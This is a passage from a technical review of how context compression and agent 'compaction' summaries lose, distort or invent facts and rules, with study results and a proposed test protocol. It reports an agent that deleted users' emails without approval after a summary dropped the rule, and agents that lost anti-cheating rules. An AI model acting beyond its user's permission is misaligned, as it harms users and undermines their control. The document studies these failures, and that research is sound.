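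While the model is running, PAR adds structured noise to the numbers that encode each token's position. It also detects when the model is overconfident in a word suggested by its knowledge of language, and then shifts attention back to the important parts of the image. Yao and colleagues report that PAR reduced the character error rate by 12%, with the clearest benefit in long contexts, and that performance on standard tests held up. If the 12% is a relative reduction, an error rate of 10% would fall to 8.8%, so most errors would remain.

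Repairs like this may also fail on other material. Karamolegkou and colleagues tested two other methods that strengthen the influence of the image without retraining, though they did not test PAR. M3ID lowered the character error rate of Qwen3-VL-2B by 1.1 points in Greek but raised it by 7.8 points in Arabic. VCD lowered it by 3.0 points in Arabic and had no significant effect in Greek.

Training can address the problem earlier. *HisDoc-OCR*, a system for historical Chinese documents, gives extra weight to the first occurrence of each character, because a model can often predict later occurrences from the text it has already written. A name that appears only once would therefore count for more. By contrast, the importance weights that Deng and colleagues used for gist tokens favour words that depend on earlier text. The *HisDoc-OCR* method could still fail on a shrunken page, because training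 weights cannot restore a character that the image no longer shows.

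## Summaries written by a model: facts and decisions that change

AI agents can work on a task for hours and fill their context window with files, commands and results. Most then replace this history with a summary written by a language model, a step developers call compaction. A person can usually read such a summary, unlike a memory token, but it can still lead to a different conclusion from the original. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, had models judge companies from their financial filings and then from 20-bullet summaries of the same filings. The judgement changed in 31.5% of cases, compared with 7.0% when the models read the filing again.

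### How a summary replaces the history

AWS's *Compaction* describes how Anthropic's Claude models summarize long conversations. When the input passes a threshold (150,000 tokens by default), the model summarizes the conversation so far and continues from the summary. Later requests leave out everything before the summary. In the page's example, 180,000 tokens of history become a summary of 3,500, a compression ratio of about 51x. The default prompt instructs the model to include anything that would help it continue, including "the state, next steps, learnings etc.", but does not mention rules that the user has set.

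Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, write each compaction as

$$M_t = \mathcal{C}(P, M_{t-1}, H_t, R_t).$$

The compressor $\mathcal{C}$ receives the task prompt $P$, the previous summary $M_{t-1}$, the history since then $H_t$ and the latest exchange $R_t$. It writes a new summary $M_t$, and the agent continues from $P$, $M_t$ and $R_t$. The older history influences the agent only through $M_t$. This version keeps the task prompt word for word, but some agents summarise it too.

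Other products follow the same pattern with small differences. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* recommends a newer version that can keep recent turns word for word. Inspect, a testing tool from the UK AI Security Institute, compacts by default when the context window is 90% full, according to the institute's *Compaction*. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) reports that most popular agents rely on summaries, and that OpenAI's coding agent Codex displays a warning that repeated compaction can make the model less accurate.

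### Two thousand facts in 3,000 characters

In March 2026, Zahn and Chana tested how many separate facts survive one summary (*Facts as First-Class Objects*). They generated 2,000 artificial facts about drugs, each with a compound, a target, a type of measurement and a value. For example, compound DRG-0042 has a binding affinity of 47.3 nM for target TGT-017. Claude Sonnet 4.5 compressed the list from 111,000 characters to about 3,000, a ratio of 36.7x. They then asked for 20 randomly chosen facts and accepted only the exact value.

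With the full list, the model answered every question correctly. With the summary, it gave the right value for 40% of the facts and replied that it did not have the information for the other 60%. It gave no wrong values, so the summary had omitted facts rather than replaced them.

The test could hardly have detected knowledge overwriting, because the compounds were invented. It could detect drift, because attaching a value to the wrong compound would produce a wrong answer. But with 20 questions, a true error rate of up to about 14% could still produce no errors.

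The 60% figure is also uncertain, because it comes from 12 of 20 answers in a single run, which gives a 95% interval of about 39% to 78%. The loss across the whole list was probably greater than 60%. If the summary held 40% of the list, it fitted 800 facts into 3,000 characters, or fewer than four characters per fact, which is barely enough for the value alone. In another test in the same paper, Sonnet 4.5 recalled 25% of the facts at 2x compression and none at 5x, 10x or 20x. It seems unlikely that it could recall 40% at 36.7x, unless the 20 questions happened to cover a disproportionate number of the facts that the summary kept.

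A list of unrelated values is close to a worst case for summarization, since nothing in it is repeated or unimportant. Summaries of ordinary documents can fail differently, and in He and colleagues' study the faulty ones contained a wrong answer about as often as they omitted the correct one.

### Summaries of summaries

A long task may need many compactions, each of which starts from the previous summary. *KVMem* (2026) explains why a lost detail cannot return. If two different histories $H_1$ and $H_2$ produce the same summary, so that

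$$\mathcal{C}(H_1) = \mathcal{C}(H_2),$$

then a model that sees only the summary cannot tell which history it came from. Even a small loss therefore adds up. If every compaction kept 80% of the remaining details, 51% would be left after three and 11% after ten.

Colaco and Lahjouji predict that errors will grow faster than the number of compactions, because a mistake in one summary also affects which information goes into the next.

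Zahn and Chana measured the loss of project rules over three compactions. They stated each of 20 rules once in an 88-turn conversation, summarised it, added more work, and summarised again. On average over five runs, the model retained 91% of the rules after the first compaction, 62% after the second and 46% after the third. The first summary was nine times shorter than the conversation but still had more than 100 characters for each rule. This may explain why 9x compression did so little damage here when 5x erased the drug facts. The damage depends on how many separate details a summary must hold as well as on the compression ratio.

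All the rules were unusual, such as a limit of seven retries instead of the usual three. When the summary omitted a rule, the agent used the usual setting without expressing any doubt, so the effect on its work was the same as if the summary had overwritten the rule. The published table gives the number of rules that survived, but not how often the agent replaced a lost rule with a default.

A fact's position alone can determine whether a summary loses it. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) tracks one line of a running summary that described a user's loyalty to a skincare brand. As the summary grew, the line moved from 40% of the way through the text to 93%. The system then cut off the end of the summary to keep it within a word limit, and the line was lost. By session 50, the only remaining mention of skincare was about the user's niece.

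Repeated rewriting can also cause semantic drift. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) finds that an agent's stored notes increasingly misstate when an event happened and whether it was planned, uncertain or real. In one case, a woman's plan for an academy became a statement that she "is actively building" it. Distorted notes raised the failure rate on later questions by 84 to 93 percentage points, and missing notes raised it by 93 to 99.5 points on questions that needed them. Distorted and missing notes are about equally harmful by this measure, but a model at least has a chance of detecting that a note is missing.

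### Rules that disappear from the summary

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, show that an agent can break a rule after compaction omits it. They asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion and told it not to act until they approved. It deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions. After compaction, a scripted message told it to continue, and it deleted emails without approval in 30 of them.

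The summary omitted the rule in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of them (37%). In the 25 sessions where the summary kept the rule, the agent deleted emails in two (8%). In one published example, the summary omitted the rule and also described the task as deleting promotional and spam emails, although the user had asked only for suggestions. This drift made the deletions look like the next step.

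In wider tests, summaries and simpler compressors kept only 17% of such rules on average. On one set of agent sessions, about 90% of the rules were kept when the history was 10,000 tokens long, but far fewer were kept at 100,000. The compressed versions stayed about the same length while covering ten times as much material, so there was less room for each rule.

Wang and colleagues mostly inserted their rules into unrelated conversations, which may have made the rules look unimportant. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, studied 269 instructions from 44 real coding sessions and found that 81% survived the next compaction. The losses were uneven:

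| Type of instruction | Share lost |
|---|---|
| What to build | 6.2% |
| How to work | 35.9% |
| What to leave alone | 36.8% |

Salle and colleagues also ran agents on long programming tasks in which the summary replaced the whole history, including the task prompt and its three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary left out 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth left out 1.93 and the thirtieth left out 2.65, even though the summary prompt included an instruction to keep constraints that should persist.

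Some of this rise may come from differences between models. GPT-5.3-Codex left out an average of 2.73 rules per summary, compared with 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6. At the lowest threshold, the GPT models compacted 15 to 28 times per run, so they may dominate the later averages.

Task scores showed little of this damage, and for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 they stayed about the same whether the agent compacted often or rarely. An agent can recover its progress by rereading its files, but the rules existed only in the conversation. A task score can therefore stay high when the agent loses rules, much as BLEU can stay high when a name changes.

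In both studies, a language model judged whether each rule was still in the summary. This method is good at finding omissions, but its yes-or-no answers don't show when a rule's meaning has changed. If "don't delete anything until I confirm" became "be careful when deleting", the judge would have to mark the rule as either present or lost. Switching to a different judge also raised the measured share of lost instructions in the real coding sessions from 19% to 24.5%.

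### Entries that the history does not support

Min and Chen worked in the other direction, from the summary back to the history. They ran an agent 270 times on tasks such as sending messages and managing accounts, using the summary prompt of OpenClaw, a widely used agent. It failed 44 times. The researchers set aside nine failures that came from a faulty task, then traced each of the other 35 to the action that caused it. In 29 of them, the agent was carrying out a specific entry in the summary. The entries had these problems:

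| Problem | Runs | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Restated the task with a different meaning | 15 | Semantic drift |
| Called for a result that the task did not expect | 5 | Fabricated addition |
| Contradicted a result that the agent had received | 3 | Possibly overwriting |
| Repeated the agent's earlier choice, or treated a partial result as complete | 6 | Mixed |

In one case of drift, a user asked the agent to send a friend some film titles "as per their request". The summary turned this into an instruction to send the list of films. The agent sent every title in the user's notes, including ones the friend had not asked for.

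The three contradictions count as knowledge overwriting only if the false statements were what the model would have predicted, and the study does not show that they were. This method misses most omissions, because a missing rule leaves no entry to trace.

Summary prompts encourage the model to add information. Min and Chen collected 29 summary prompts from agent systems, and 21 of them included a request for decisions or next steps. A next step is often the summarising model's own inference, but the agent later reads it alongside recorded facts. In OpenClaw's summaries, up to 67.7% of the to-do entries had no source in the results the agent had received, compared with 3.4% of the entries for exact identifiers.

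Unsupported decisions and to-dos in a summary do not always cause failure. A typical summary contained about four, yet the agent succeeded in 226 of the 270 runs. Some of the failures might also have happened without compaction. On a separate set of tasks, the agent solved 84.1% with its full history and 76.8% with summaries, so its failure rate with full history was already about two-thirds of its rate with summaries.

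### When a summary changes an investment decision

Lee and colleagues measured how summaries affect decisions. They used 300 management discussions from quarterly filings and 297 transcripts of earnings calls, in which executives discuss their results with analysts. All came from large US companies in fiscal 2025. A language model compressed each document into exactly 20 bullets, about 4% of its original length.

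Two other models, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5, then read either the source or the summary. They gave probabilities that the company's shares would fall by more than 5% in the next quarter ("bear"), rise by more than 5% ("bull"), or do neither ("neutral"). Each model read each text three times, and the researchers averaged its answers. The most probable outcome is the decision, and the flip rate is the share of documents for which it changes:

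$$\text{Flip} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[\hat v_c^{(i)} \ne \hat v_s^{(i)}\big].$$

Here $N$ is the number of documents, $\hat v_s$ is the decision from the source, and $\hat v_c$ is the decision from the compressed text. The term in the sum is 1 when the two decisions differ and 0 when they agree.

A model can also change its mind when it reads the same document twice, so Lee and colleagues measured this as a baseline:

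| Input | Filings | Earnings calls |
|---|---|---|
| Original document, read again | 7.0% | 5.7% |
| Summary by GPT-5.4-mini | 31.5% | 24.9% |
| Summary by GPT-5.4-mini, written in sections | 30.1% | 29.8% |
| Words deleted by LongLLMLingua | 43.0% | 40.8% |
| Words deleted by LLMLingua | 49.8% | 59.7% |

Four models wrote summaries from the same prompt, and each model's summaries flipped more than twice as many decisions as rereading did. The study gives exact rates for GPT-5.4-mini and shows the other three models' rates in a chart.

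The 7.0% baseline is an average over two models, and the published spread implies that one changed its decision on about 3% of the filings and the other on about 11%. Summaries by GPT-5.4-mini changed 33.0% of Gemini's decisions and 29.9% of Claude's, much more than the noise in either model.

Some compressors shifted decisions towards "bear" and others towards "bull". Decisions based on two compressors' summaries of the same document agreed only about 75% of the time.

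#### Missing context

To find out what the summaries left out, Lee and colleagues used a language model to split the sources into individual facts and label them. Headline facts carry the main signal, such as a rise in sales. Context facts affect how to read a headline, for example by comparing the rise with the previous year or warning that it may not last. The rest are background. In the filings, context made up 25% of the facts in the source but only 9% of those in the summaries. The change was smaller for earnings calls, which are shorter.

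In one example, management at the defence company Lockheed Martin said on a call that the opportunity from Golden Dome, a planned US missile-defence system, was still changing and impossible to quantify. Management also warned that past charges on older programmes did not rule out further problems. GPT-5.4-mini left out this warning and wrote that "Munitions and Golden Dome are the main new upside", and the decision changed from neutral to bull. The missing warning is an omission, while the bullet about Golden Dome is semantic drift because it presents an uncertain opportunity as a firm one.

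The researchers then added missing facts back to summaries that had flipped a decision. For filings, adding context facts restored the original decision in 37% of cases, while adding the same number of background or randomly chosen facts restored it in 16–19%. For earnings calls, the figures were 33% and 19–27%. At least for filings, missing context therefore explains some of the flips, so a summary can change a decision by leaving facts out even if every sentence in it is true.

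When Lee and colleagues asked GPT-5.4-mini to keep the comparisons and caveats that give a fact its meaning, the flip rate for filings fell from 31.5% to 21.2%, with the same limit of 20 bullets. The fall for earnings calls, from 24.9% to 22.1%, could be due to chance. In a smaller test, flips stayed well above the baseline even with up to 40 bullets, so extra space alone was not enough.

#### What a flipped decision reveals

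A flip shows that something relevant to the decision changed, but not whether the cause was omission, overwriting or drift. The test also misses errors that do not change the decision, such as a wrong figure in a clearly positive report. Adding facts back isolates omission better, because it restores missing facts and leaves false ones in place. Most of the flips remained after this step, and the study does not divide them by cause or test for overwriting. The compressor was given each company's name and could have used information from its training, but finding such cases would require checking each statement against the source.

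A changed decision isn't always worse, since the original may have been wrong. But results from a commercial forecasting product suggest that the summaries removed useful information. Lee and colleagues compared the product's forecasts with actual returns in the next quarter. Their relative figures imply that the correlation was about an eighth lower when the product used ordinary summaries instead of the full documents. They do not publish the correlations themselves or a margin of error.

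### Compared with soft compression

A readable summary makes it much easier to find where an error began. In the Mr. Tree experiment with gist tokens, the researchers could not tell from a wrong answer whether the food was missing from the memory. With a written summary, they could have looked for it. The error occurred during compression if the summary contains a different food or none, and during answering if it contains the right one.

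Feng, Wang and colleagues compared hard and soft compression on the same kind of task in *On the Effectiveness of Context Compression for Repository-Level Tasks* (2026), but their scores are weak evidence about faithfulness. They had models complete or write code using compressed files from the same software project. On one task, soft compression at 4x scored up to 28.3% higher in BLEU than the full files. On another, deleting words was no better than providing no files once compression reached about 7x to 12x. The soft compressors had trained on more than 10,000 examples from the same benchmark, which may account for much of their lead. BLEU cannot distinguish a missing function name from a wrong one, and none of the hard compressors wrote summaries.

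*Beyond Compaction* (2026) points out that errors in a summary cannot be detected from the compacted text alone. The bullet about Golden Dome, for example, is as clear and grammatical as an accurate one. Text with words deleted looks damaged, which may make a reader more careful, but a fluent summary gives no such warning. Finding its errors requires comparing it with the original, which an agent that has just compacted its history no longer has in its context. Some researchers therefore propose checking summaries against their sources or storing important facts as separate records.

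Some systems also limit what a developer can inspect or correct. OpenAI returns the compacted history in encrypted form and describes it as "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable". Anthropic's newer version returns readable text with a digital signature, but according to AWS, the system rejects an altered summary. A developer who finds a wrong date can request a new summary or add a correction after it, but cannot change the date in the summary.

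## Ways to check and protect facts during compression

The best time to check a compressed text is before the system discards the original. One method tests whether a set of questions can be answered from the compressed text. Others store important facts in separate records, or train the compressor to keep the information needed to answer a particular question. Most results on ordinary questions are encouraging. But only one of these studies measured performance on contradicted facts, and the system it tested does not compress text. None measured how often a model swaps who did what to whom.

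### Checking the short version with a blind reader

*MemFolder* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for agents that keep notes about past conversations. The system groups related notes, mainly by similarity, and a language model then merges and shortens each group.

A planner reads the original notes and lists separate facts, about one for every ten tokens. For each fact, it writes a question and the expected answer, rates the fact's importance as high, medium or low, and marks whether a reader could infer it from the other facts or from common knowledge. A compressor then writes a short version in a compact notation, in which "~" means "not" and an arrow means one thing changed into another. A blind reader tries to answer the questions from the short version without seeing the notes, with instructions to reply "UNKNOWN" if the answer is not there. A judge compares the replies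 with the expected answers. If a required fact is missing, the compressor receives a list of what to restore and tries again, for up to three rounds in all.

In one published example, twelve notes about a user's interest in mental health took up 92 tokens. The first compressed version had 44 tokens and left out that the user values counselling and support groups. When asked about this, the blind reader answered "sharing stories and giving others hope", a different fact from the notes. Checking only for "UNKNOWN" would have missed the loss, but the judge caught it, and the second version restored the fact at 50 tokens.

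The other two published examples contain apparent errors that passed the check. In one, the final version omits a line about the user being grateful for sharing their journey, although the planner had marked all four facts in the group as required. The question for that fact is not published, so it may have asked about something else. In the other, "is carrying on volunteering at the youth center" in the notes became "A -> volunteering at youth center" in the stored version, which turns a continuing activity into a change. The stored version also marks Caroline's wish to keep making a difference as uncertain. A reader could miss this semantic drift and still answer a question such as where Caroline volunteers.

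The researchers measured the effect of the check on two sets of questions about long conversations:

| Notes | LoCoMo | Tokens per note | LongMemEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged but not shortened | 59.3% | 20.6 | 55.0% |
| Shortened without the check | 54.7% | 11.9 | 50.4% |
| Shortened with the check | 56.6% | 12.3 | 51.8% |

The check recovered 1.9 of the 4.6 points lost on LoCoMo and 1.4 of the 4.6 lost on LongMemEval. The LongMemEval gain could be noise. With only one round, a failed check cannot lead to a revision, so the score should be about the same as without a check, but on LongMemEval it was 1.6 points lower, at 48.8%. The scoring is also lenient, because the judge is instructed to accept any final answer that "touches on the same topic" as the correct one.

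Each group needs up to ten model calls, one for the planner and three for each round. Merging the 310,120 notes in LongMemEval into half as many groups could therefore take about 1.5 million calls. The agent can reuse the short versions for every later question, so it makes these calls only once.

### When the source contradicts common knowledge

Facts marked as inferable get the least protection. The compressor drops them first, they count for half as much in the score, and the check never requires them. This is safe as long as the source agrees with common knowledge.

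The planner should mark the colour of a white strawberry as not inferable, since common knowledge gives the wrong answer. But it could judge the topic instead of the stated value, and mark the colour as inferable because people know what colour strawberries are. The compressor would then drop "white", and the check could pass even if the blind reader answered "red". An agent that fills gaps with common knowledge would also say "red", so the omission would lead to knowledge overwriting.

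Even a correctly labelled fact may be lost. The planner's instructions rate modifiers as low in importance and the direction of a relation as medium. The check never requires facts of low importance, and it requires medium ones only when the target length is at least 65% of the original. A compressed text could therefore pass the check after dropping the word "white", or "in mice" from a sentence about a drug trial. At shorter targets, it could also lose who sold to whom. The instructions rate negations and exact names, dates and numbers as high, so these are better protected.

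Liu, Lu and colleagues tested the system only on ordinary questions about conversations and videos. Some facts in LongMemEval change during a conversation, but the new facts don't necessarily contradict common knowledge. A possible safeguard could be to have a reader guess the answer to each question without the notes. If the guess differs from the notes, the fact can't be inferred, and the check should require the notes to include it.

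### Records outside the summary

Another approach stores important facts outside the summary. In *Compress the Context, Keep the Commitments*, Trukhina and Vashkelis (2026) propose Context Codec, which turns a conversation into records of the facts, decisions and limits that later answers must respect. The instruction "no external libraries" becomes a record with the subject "external_libraries", the predicate "allowed" and the value "false". The record also includes how binding the instruction is, what it applies to, which message it came from, how confident the extracting model is, and how harmful losing it would be.

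After writing a short version, the system decodes it back into records and compares them with the most important original records. If they do not match, or if confidence is low, the system can add the exact source wording, allow a longer version, or leave the text uncompressed. It always keeps the source wording of safety limits.

Two records conflict if they have the same type, subject, predicate and scope but incompatible values. This rule makes it easy to detect that a strawberry has changed from white to red. A swapped sale is harder to recognise because "Arle sold" and "Brook sold" have different subjects, so the system would find one missing record and one extra record instead of a conflict.

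Trukhina and Vashkelis also list eight kinds of error, most of which are forms of omission or semantic drift:

| Error | Example | Closest general term |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | "No libraries" disappears | Omission |
| Weakening | "Output only runnable HTML" becomes "provide code" | Semantic drift |
| Mutation | "350 agents" becomes "several agents" | Drift, or overwriting if the new value is the expected one |
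| Polarity flip | "No assets" becomes "include assets" | Semantic drift |
| Scope error | A reset button for a simulation resets only its chart | Semantic drift |
| Decision error | A rejected option returns as available | Semantic drift |
| Hallucinated commitment | A new requirement appears | Fabricated addition |
| Safety-boundary erasure | A "defensive-only" limit disappears | Omission |

Trukhina and Vashkelis ran a very small test. They marked 12 to 15 commitments in each of five prompts and conversations, then wrote and scored the compressed versions themselves. Free prose cut the length by 68% and kept 61% of the commitments. The main version of their compact notation kept all the commitments but cut the length by only 22%. Carefully structured prose also kept them all and cut the length by 24%, although the researchers describe the notation as slightly more compact in the paper's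 discussion. Both are compression ratios of about 1.3x, far below the 51x in AWS's example of an agent's summary. Trukhina and Vashkelis also describe a fairer test, in which a model that has not seen the original decodes the short version, but they did not run it.

Zahn and Chana's Knowledge Objects are simpler. Each record holds a subject, a predicate, an object and the fact's origin, and the system computes a lookup key from the subject and predicate. When a question arrives, a small model extracts its subject and predicate, the system fetches the matching record, and a larger model answers from it. This method answered all 20 drug questions correctly, compared with 40% from a summary, and kept all 20 of the unusual project rules. It got 15 of 19 questions that each needed two facts right, compared with six when the model had all 500 facts in its prompt. A query cost $0.002, compared with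 $0.57 with 7,000 facts in the prompt. Extracting 1,000 facts from conversations cost $0.36.

The comparison with summaries is uneven because the store does not compress anything. At about 100 bytes per record, 2,000 facts take more space than the original list. The store saves space in the prompt, which holds one record instead of the whole list. The drug facts were also ready-made tuples, with exactly one value for each subject and predicate. In real documents, a 2019 trial and a 2020 trial may report different values for the same drug and target, and the two records would share a key unless the extractor included the year in the key. When questions used unusual wording, only 80% of lookups succeeded.

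Both proposals depend on correct extraction, which Trukhina and Vashkelis call the main bottleneck. If the extracting model writes "red" for a white strawberry, the record preserves the error. Neither study tested swapped roles or facts that contradict common knowledge. The project rules come closest, since each departed from a usual setting.

A correct record may also fail to help if a faulty summary is still in the context. *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* (2026) reports that models often repeat an outdated fact from old text even when the correction is in the same context. Replacing the wrong statement would therefore be safer than adding a record that contradicts it.

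### Compression guided by the question

A compressor can use its space better if it is given the question along with the passage. Suppose a passage contains ten unrelated facts of 10 bits each, and the decoder can extract 20 bits from the memory tokens. Without the question, the compressor can keep only two facts in full, so a randomly chosen question has a one in five chance of being about one of them. If the compressor has the question, it can keep the fact needed to answer it and still have 10 bits left.

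*Rethinking Soft Compression in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes SeleCom, a compressor trained on this principle. It reads the question together with a document and produces two vectors, for a compression ratio of about 82x. Its training data are about 14 million questions and answers that a language model wrote from Wikipedia passages, and the training loss rewards only the right answer, not reconstruction of the passage. Training took about 52 hours on a server with eight graphics cards. On HotpotQA, SeleCom matched the reference answer exactly for 44.5% of questions, compared with 42.9% for a model that had the full text and the same final training.

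However, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compressing Everything*, found that SeleCom produced very similar vectors for different questions about the same document. Their own system, CoMem, adds a contrastive loss, which rewards the compressor for making some vectors alike and others different. Each training batch contains one document and eight questions about it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cl}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{e^{s(m_i,\,c_i)/\tau}}{e^{s(m_i,\,c_i)/\tau}+\sum_{j\ne i}e^{s(m_i,\,m_j)/\tau}}.$$

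Here $m_i$ is the average of the memory tokens for question $i$, $c_i$ is the average of the document's vectors, $s$ is their similarity, $N$ is the batch size, and $\tau$ sets how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. The loss falls when the memory for a question resembles the document and differs from the memories for the other questions. Training adds 0.1 times this loss to the usual loss for answers.

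CoMem also lets the memory tokens attend to each other in both directions, and the contrastive loss helps only with this change. After the first stage of training at 32x compression, accuracy on HotpotQA was 24.5% with neither, 14.9% with the contrastive loss alone and 52.1% with both.

The next table gives final results with Mistral-7B as the decoder. An answer counts as correct if it contains all the words of the expected answer. The last two columns show how often the model could repeat a seven-digit number hidden in five documents.

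| Input | Sees the question | HotpotQA, 4x | HotpotQA, 32x | Number, 4x | Number, 32x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICAE | No | 40.4% | 31.6% | 78.2% | 30.8% |
| PISCO | No | 65.5% | 56.8% | 96.0% | 57.8% |
| SeleCom | Yes | – | 34.5% | – | 0.0% |
| CoMem | Yes | 69.4% | 62.0% | 97.2% | 61.2% |

With the full text, the model scored 77.5% on HotpotQA and 88.6% on the numbers. SeleCom recovered none of the numbers, though it matched the full text on ordinary questions in its own study. So a compressor that sees the question can still lose an arbitrary detail. PISCO, which never sees the question, scored only about one to five points below CoMem. In a separate test at higher compression ratios, many of CoMem's wrong answers contained part of the right number.

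Zhang, Yuan and colleagues tested compression without a known question by replacing the question with a general instruction to keep all potentially useful information. At 32x compression, average accuracy across four sets of questions fell from 54.8% to 40.2%. The loss could be larger if the memory had been built for a different question, because training makes memories for different questions less alike, but they did not report that test. An agent usually cannot know what it will need to recall many steps later. Keeping the original text and compressing it again for each question avoids the problem but saves little computation. At 32x, CoMem generated answers 4.4 times faster than a model with the full text, but that figure excludes compression time, and the estimated total computation was 2% higher.

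Neither SeleCom's nor CoMem's tests included contradicted facts or swapped roles. A compressor that receives the question creates a new risk, because it can answer from its own knowledge and pass that answer to the decoder. Wikipedia mostly agrees with what language models have learned, so SeleCom's training can reward a remembered answer as much as one taken from the document. The contrastive loss does not prevent this, since it compares only averages of vectors. When later questions are unknown, it seems more suitable to use methods that preserve more of the whole text, such as the added restoration loss for gist tokens or xRAG's training on single sentences.

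### Training on contradicted facts

In *TokenMem*, Yu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained and tested a system on contradicted facts. The system changes how a frozen language model reads a retrieved passage, but does not shorten the passage. In an ordinary prompt, the passage and the question compete for a fixed amount of attention. TokenMem gives the passage a separate attention step in every layer, and a small trained adapter controls how much weight the result gets.

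Training has two phases. The model first learns from 50,000 news questions that it can answer only with the passage. It then also trains on passages that support a false answer, and the loss rewards it for following them. The table shows how often each model gave the passage's answer when the passage contradicted common knowledge:

| Model | Science, ordinary prompt | Science, TokenMem | Medicine, ordinary prompt | Medicine, TokenMem |
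|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 20.0% | 69.0% | 52.3% | 70.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 19.1% | 83.5% | 47.6% | 84.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.6% | 41.2% | 45.4% | 27.6% |

Without the second phase, the rate fell to almost zero, so the separate attention step alone was not enough. The gain also came with lower accuracy on ordinary medical questions, which fell from 86.3% to 73.7% for Qwen3-4B and from 85.5% to 54.7% for Llama.

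The comparison favours TokenMem, which received whole passages and trained on the same kind of contradictions as the test used. LLMLingua-2 had cut the passages in the ordinary prompts to 64 tokens, which may have removed some of the contradicted facts. But the effect of the second phase does not depend on this comparison, and it suggests that soft compressors should also train on passages that contradict common knowledge. The published training methods for SeleCom and CoMem do not include such passages.

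### A test protocol for one compressor

A single test could measure how often a compressor overwrites facts, swaps roles and drops qualifiers when it produces memory tokens at 4x, 16x and 64x compression for a fixed decoder.

The first part uses facts that the decoder already knows, such as where Einstein was born. Researchers ask the decoder each question without any text and keep 500 facts for which it gives the familiar answer, since only these can create a knowledge conflict. They should not remove items because a compressor got them right, which would exaggerate the differences between compressors. For each fact, they write two versions of a passage that differ in nothing else. One says that Einstein was born in Germany and the other, in an example from Guo and colleagues, that he was born in France. The decoder answers the same question from the full text and from the memory tokens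 at each ratio. The results might look like these invented figures:

| Input | Ordinary passage: familiar answer | Contradicted passage: source's answer | Contradicted passage: familiar answer | Contradicted passage: other or none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No text | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Full text | 99% | 88% | 9% | 3% |
| 4x | 99% | 84% | 12% | 4% |
| 16x | 97% | 62% | 31% | 7% |
| 64x | 92% | 14% | 70% | 16% |

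At 16x, accuracy on contradicted facts is 26 points lower than with the full text, and an increase in familiar answers accounts for 22 of those points. The decoder gives familiar answers 9% of the time even with the full text, so compression doesn't cause those errors. Accuracy on the ordinary passages falls by only two points, so a test without contradictions would show almost no harm at 16x. With 500 facts, the margin of error on the 62% is about four points.

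Familiar answers alone do not show whether the memory tokens lost "France" or stored "Germany". The deletion test proposed for the white strawberry can tell the two cases apart by adding a third version of the passage that leaves out the birthplace.

The second part tests whether compression preserves who did what to whom, using 500 pairs of sentences such as "The doctor examined the patient" and "The patient examined the doctor". The question for both is "Who was examined?", and a pair counts as correct only if both answers are right. A decoder that always answers "the patient" gets half the questions right but none of the pairs. Some pairs should use names with no expected roles, such as Arle and Brook.

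The third part tests qualifiers. It uses 500 passages, each with one version that includes a qualifier and another that omits it. For example, in one version a drug reduced tumour growth in mice, and the other doesn't mention the species. The model must say which animals the study used, or, for the second version, that the species isn't given. This detects both lost qualifiers and invented ones. Exceptions need similar questions, such as "except maybe Thorin" in a sentence from Guo and colleagues about the dwarves being funny.

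Researchers need to use the same decoder and prompt for all three parts and report results separately for each compression ratio. They should also measure BLEU on the same passages, so that a gap between BLEU and accuracy cannot come from using different texts. For a question-guided compressor, they should compress each passage twice, once for the question they will ask and once for a different question.

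The whole test takes about 12,500 short answers, plus those for the deleted facts and any second question. With these invented figures, a user who can accept three extra overwritten facts per hundred contradicted ones could use 4x compression but not 16x.
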